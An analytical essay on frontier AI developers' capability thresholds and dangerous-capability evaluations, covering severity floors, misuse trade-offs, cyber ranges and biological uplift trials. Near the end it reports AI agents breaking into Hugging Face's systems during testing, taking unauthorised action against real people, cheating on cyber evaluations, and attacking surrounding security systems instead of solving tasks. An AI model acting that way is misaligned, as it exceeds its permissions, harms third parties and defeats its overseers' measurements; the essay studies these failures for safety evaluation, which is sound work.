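The lower floor of $1 billion can still be harder to meet, because it applies to "a single incident". A thousand separate attacks that each cost $2 million would do $2 billion of damage in total, but none would come near the floor. The rise in breaches in Japan in 2026 looked more like many separate attacks than one enormous one. The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm is not limited to single incidents, so enough small attacks might meet it. OpenAI seems to have had that possibility in mind, judging by its High cyber threshold.

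A floor counted in deaths and dollars takes no account of who the victims are. It leaves out most discriminating harm, because attackers who choose their victims carefully usually target few people. If a government used AI to find and murder ten exiled journalists, the ten deaths would fall below both of OpenAI's floors. The French-speaking activist's political database would probably fall below them too, although it made supporters of a movement easier to find. If AI mainly reduces D(s), the capability needed for discriminating harm, when there are only a few victims, none of these thresholds is likely to detect the change.

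Counting victims also leaves out the wider consequences of attacking a particular target. Assassinating a head of government kills one person but could start a war. The theft of state secrets may do the victims great harm that nobody can measure in money, as in the SolarWinds operation. Companies could include such indirect effects when they estimate severity, but the effects would be much harder to estimate than deaths in an epidemic.

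### The case for a high bar

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the current version, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but is "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. It also objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

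OpenAI responds to the criticism that its floor is too high by arguing that a high floor helps the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and says it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on catastrophic risks.

Limited attention is a good reason to focus thresholds on the largest attacks. A rare but enormous attack can account for more expected deaths than all smaller attacks combined, and a safety team that also had to track every lesser harm might do a worse job on the one that matters most.

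The reply that other policies cover lesser harms is less convincing. A usage policy forbids certain uses of a model, but it doesn't normally commit the company to testing for a particular ability and adding safeguards once a model has it, as a capability threshold is supposed to. A company can therefore prohibit lesser harms without promising to act before a model makes them easy to cause.

Anthropic now commits to less under its thresholds than it used to. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3.4, it separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It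 does promise to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also says it can't yet give highly specific details of which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

A lower threshold would also hinder people who mean no harm. In 2023, AI policy researchers Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell called this the misuse–use trade-off. Restricting what people can do with a model may prevent some misuse, but it may also prevent a greater amount of legitimate use.

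The company faces a sorting problem similar to that of Herley's fraudster, because dangerous users are rare and often look like everyone else. Suppose a model gets ten million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people who mean harm. A filter that blocks 90% of the malicious questions and 1% of the others would stop 90 malicious questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, or about 1,111 harmless questions for each malicious one. If each wrongly blocked question costs the user a dollar's worth of time, the filter is worthwhile only if blocking a malicious question prevents more than $1,111 of expected harm.

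Suppose each malicious question has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack. Blocking it then prevents the following amount of expected harm:

| Damage if the attack happens | Expected harm prevented per malicious question blocked | Worth blocking 1,111 harmless questions? |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $200,000 | Yes, easily |
| $1 billion | $1,000 | Not quite |
| $1 million | $1 | No |

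On these invented figures, the filter is clearly worthwhile at the severity floor in OpenAI's own policy and roughly breaks even at the floor in its legal framework. This is a good argument for saving burdensome restrictions for the worst harms, but the calculation also depends on how likely the harm is. If one malicious question in a hundred led to the $1 million crime, blocking each such question would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, and the filter would be worthwhile again. A high severity floor can therefore exclude frequent, smaller harms that would justify safeguards by the same reasoning.

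The trade-off also depends on how well the company can tell malicious users from harmless ones. Anthropic lets some trusted users past its filters. If trusted users asked 90% of the harmless questions and none of the malicious ones, the filter would block only 111 harmless questions for each malicious one, and restrictions would make sense even for much less severe harms. But a restriction prevents little misuse if attackers can easily switch to another model. Many of the attackers in the NCSC's warning were using cheap models, so stricter rules for the most expensive ones might have inconvenienced defenders without stopping many attacks.

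A threshold can also be too low to be informative. If a company counted any help with any crime, all its models would already have crossed the threshold. Google's two levels for CBRN are a reasonable compromise, since they attach lighter duties to smaller harms and keep the heavier ones for severe harm. A similar lower level for cyberattacks could cover cheap, high-volume attacks on poorly defended systems, which do a lot of damage in total even though no single attack is severe. Google has no such level yet, but says it may add lower levels for other risks as its analysis develops.

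## What the tests measure

A capability threshold takes effect only when a developer concludes that a model has reached it, and developers base that conclusion largely on dangerous capability evaluations. Most of these evaluations are question sets that test what a model knows, simulated tasks that test what it can do by itself, or uplift trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't.

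Ideally, a test would show whether a person with the model has enough capability to cause harm of severity s. For an attacker who will accept any victim, that means at least N(s). Nobody can ethically let participants carry out a real attack, so every test sets a substitute task. What the result means depends on whether the substitute is easier or harder than the harm itself:

| Substitute task | If the model passes | If the model fails |
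|---|---|---|
| Easier than the harm | It may still be unable to enable the harm | Some reassurance |
| Harder than the harm | It can probably enable the harm | Little reassurance |

A test against a well-defended target may be harder than the indiscriminate harm that matters, so failing it gives little reassurance.

A failed test can also mislead because the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of capability, but can't show that it has no more. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

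### Question sets

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A score like that shows that the model has knowledge a virologist would find useful, but not that a beginner could use it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the test doesn't directly assess successful laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance. Beam's developers used only 107 of the 279 questions, because the others require images.

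Question sets were more useful when models did badly on them. A model that knew less than experts probably couldn't replace them, so a low score was some reassurance. Leading models now outscore experts, and a high score isn't enough to tell whether a model could replace one.

### Simulated attacks on computers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with two kinds of simulated cyberattack. One is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

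Each exercise tests one skill, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must take over in a long series of steps. One range has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once it had access to them. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI reported that a newer version of the model later finished the range in six of ten attempts, and also finished a second range that the earlier version had failed to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten attempts.

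OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra concerned much harder targets. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model. Two days later it released Astra with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

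The rating was based on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

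The security company Irregular tested both models for OpenAI on 226 challenges involving current software and devices, and sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

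Expected difficulty poorly predicted how well the models did. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. This may partly be chance, but it suggests that a threshold based on how hard a target looks to experts may not match how hard it is for a model.

Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", although OpenAI gave Astra its rating partly for attacks on hardened systems. Both findings can be true because the two organisations tested different systems and "hardened" has no agreed definition. In one of Irregular's browser challenges, for instance, the testers switched off a protective barrier that Astra got past in OpenAI's tests. Whether a model counts as Critical may therefore depend on which systems the testers choose and how much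 help they give it.

### Would tests on hardened systems have flagged earlier models?

Tests on hardened systems alone would probably not have flagged OpenAI's models before Astra. OpenAI rated them no higher than High, the level below Critical. Yet GPT-5.5 could already take over a weakly defended simulated network, and Sol could solve 34 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real products. Both models would have been useful to an attacker who was content with poorly defended victims.

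OpenAI's framework as a whole did better than its Critical threshold. The company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The earlier models therefore triggered safeguards against misuse, but not the stricter duties of the Critical level.

AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defences because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models. That is a good reason to build them, but ranking the best models is different from finding out which models are dangerous. If every leading model can take over an undefended network, that test no longer helps to rank them, but it still shows that they all have this capability.

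The easier range also remains informative about weaker models. In July 2026, AISI reported that the best recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. But the NCSC's attackers were using cheap models, for which a test on weak systems may be more relevant.

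### What a low success rate means

A model that can break into 1% of systems of a certain type would probably be no help to an attacker who needs one particular system, but it would be useful to an attacker who can try thousands. Testers could easily overlook this ability, because if they try the model on ten such systems, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes.

Ten failures in ten attempts show only that the success rate is probably below about 26%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Running that many long simulated attacks would be expensive, so a report of "no successes" on a cyber range is compatible with a success rate high enough to make mass attacks worthwhile.

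Success rates also measure different things. Mythos Preview's three in ten came from repeated attempts on the same simulated network, so it measures reliability. Sol's 34 in 226 came from different challenges, so it mainly measures the range of problems the model can solve. An attacker with a fixed target mostly needs reliability against that target, while an indiscriminate attacker can do well with an unreliable model if there are enough targets and each attempt is cheap.

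If testers report only success rates, a model that succeeds 40% of the time at $100 an attempt would look 20 times as dangerous as one that succeeds 2% of the time at $1 an attempt. But the first costs $250 per success and the second costs $50, so someone who will take any victim gets five times as many successes for the same money from the second. Irregular did compare costs, and found that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per unit of text for both.

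The computing budget for a test raises a similar problem, because one budget can't represent every kind of attacker. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt on its ranges, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit. A spy who badly wants one company's secrets might pay for far more tokens than that, while a criminal attacking thousands of companies might pay for far fewer per company.

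### An uplift study on paper

The simulated attacks above test models by themselves. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, published a large study of what people can do with a model's help, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The 527 participants produced only written plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None had completed a degree in the relevant field.

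The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups:

- one group planned with only ordinary internet search, then revised their plans with help from an unreleased AI model;
- one group planned with only internet search and then stopped;
- one group had the model from the start.

Comparing the third group's plans with the first plans of the other two groups showed whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision showed whether it helped people improve an existing plan. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

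Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift, and the chemical plans showed some improvement on revision but not enough to count. Before releasing the model more widely, the developers changed its training and filters, and it no longer exceeded the criteria when retested.

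In all four fields, the experts rated at least 19% of the plans written with the model as showing expert-level instruction, but in three of them this did not lead to material uplift. This is further evidence that a model can give expert answers without making a beginner much more capable.

The rule for material uplift makes false alarms unlikely, but it could miss changes that matter. Some of the scores were estimated chances of success, for which a tenth of the range means ten percentage points. A model that raised someone's chance of success from 1% to 9% would fall short of that, even though the chance had grown ninefold. One attacker with a 9% chance would still probably fail, but among a hundred such attackers, about nine would succeed instead of one.

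The researchers also assigned the target. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved plans for causing 100 or more casualties, while the nuclear one involved acquiring and smuggling nuclear material. Fixing the target makes plans easier to compare, but it removes an indiscriminate attacker's freedom to pick the easiest victims. The study is therefore better evidence of whether the model helps with an assigned task than of the minimum capability needed to cause a given amount of harm. It also can't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans, because the scores are expert guesses.

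### Uplift in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people with the practical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that represent skills used in making viruses. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The models included o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists.

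The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In a companion survey, experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 12% without models and 27% with them. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

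After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model for more precision. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI assistance also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 AI models probably helped a little, and a very large benefit is unlikely.

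The benefit was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all they could from them.

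A reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND complicates the conclusion some people drew from the laboratory result, that practical skill is the real barrier because a person can't learn it from text. One task depended on a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer, before any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them succeeded. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a choice that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

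Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly failed anyway. But the trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and repeating it with current ones could easily show more uplift.

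Success in such a trial would not show that a person could cause harm. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and tested the tasks separately, so participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a whole project. Because the trial was easier than causing harm would be, its low success rate is somewhat reassuring about the models it covered.

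### From a test result to a risk

A trial can show that a model makes people more capable, but not how much more likely an attack becomes. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, sets out a way to estimate this. It covers one scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six inputs:

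- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
- the share of them who could succeed in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also manage the practical side without being stopped;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

The first five inputs give the annual chance of an epidemic, and all six give the expected deaths per year. Righetti estimates the inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. None of the inputs covers choosing victims, because an attacker cannot choose whom an epidemic infects.

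Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to succeed in the laboratory, and also helps them produce satisfactory plans. Without any new safeguards, the estimates change as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
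| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

The number of able people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are more likely to try. The baseline chance that a person tries in a given year is about three in ten million for them and three in a hundred million for people with bachelor's degrees. This assumption is closer to Esvelt's view that people with the motive seek out the training than to Amodei's view that trained people rarely have the motive.

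Righetti considers the evidence weak for three of the inputs: success in the laboratory, the share of people who would try, and the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic. The share of people who would try is the weakest part of the model. Trials can improve the estimate of laboratory success, but no test of an AI model can establish how many people want to start an epidemic, and attempts are too rare to provide a reliable estimate. Because the inputs are multiplied, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. If the true share were a tenth of Righetti's figure, the risk with AI would be about 0.1% a year, less than the estimate without AI.

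The laboratory trial's results are compatible with models causing anything from a drop of about ten percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about seven, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario. The comparison is rough because the trial's tasks were easier than the real work and most participants were undergraduates.

### Proposals for better measurement

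In the METR article, one of the trial's authors proposes running large uplift trials about twice a year and using question sets to check new models in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models appeared during the trial. The author accepts that this schedule suits only releases a company can reverse. If a trial finds a problem with an open-weight model, the company can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

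Several researchers want results broken down by the user's skill. METR's author calls for trials with experts, which would be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Results for experts would be especially useful because the companies' thresholds barely cover a lone expert who uses a model to make a known weapon.

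Cybersecurity results could similarly be broken down by how well the target is defended. Irregular already reports them by expected difficulty, and AISI intends to add defended ranges to its undefended ones. Without a breakdown, an average hides these differences. For example, Astra solved 38% of Irregular's challenges overall, but 63% of the easy ones and none of the elite ones.

Testers can measure volume as well as difficulty. Righetti's biological threshold is based on what share of science graduates could succeed with AI, instead of whether anyone could do something new. For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalents are cost per success and performance at different computing budgets. AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes how capable models appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving.

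Incident data would show what attackers achieve outside a laboratory. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted campaigns perform against real systems. Real attacks involve actual defences and victims the attacker chose, and AISI's current ranges include neither. But as the Japanese breach reports showed, it may not be possible to tell from a count of incidents how many involved AI or whether the attacker wanted a particular victim. Incident data would also be a poor way to learn about pandemics, because the first informative incident might itself be a pandemic.

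### Threats that nobody tests for

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluators must consider every route an attacker could take before concluding that a model doesn't increase the risk of misuse. They thought it "extremely likely" that existing evaluations would overlook important routes.

The objection is stronger for indiscriminate harm, because N(s) depends on the easiest route of all. Evaluators who examine only some of the routes may miss that one, and overlooking a route can only make the harm look more difficult than it is. An attacker who doesn't care who suffers also has more routes available than one with a fixed target, so evaluators have more to overlook.

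Events in 2026 showed that a test can itself create a danger its designers didn't plan for. During one cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes their scores harder to interpret. In these cases the models acted without permission, so the cases don't show that evaluators have overlooked a way for people to misuse models.

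OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by designing a test based on it. The company gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

Later work has also turned up obstacles that experts didn't foresee. The forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate in the laboratory trial, but the models didn't. A model can be less dangerous than its test scores suggest because of unexpected difficulties, or more dangerous because of unexpected routes.

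Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse could work in principle if evaluators were better than attackers at getting a model to do dangerous things. Evaluators have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety filters, which Hong and colleagues used. But they lose most of these advantages with open-weight models, because attackers can modify those just as freely.
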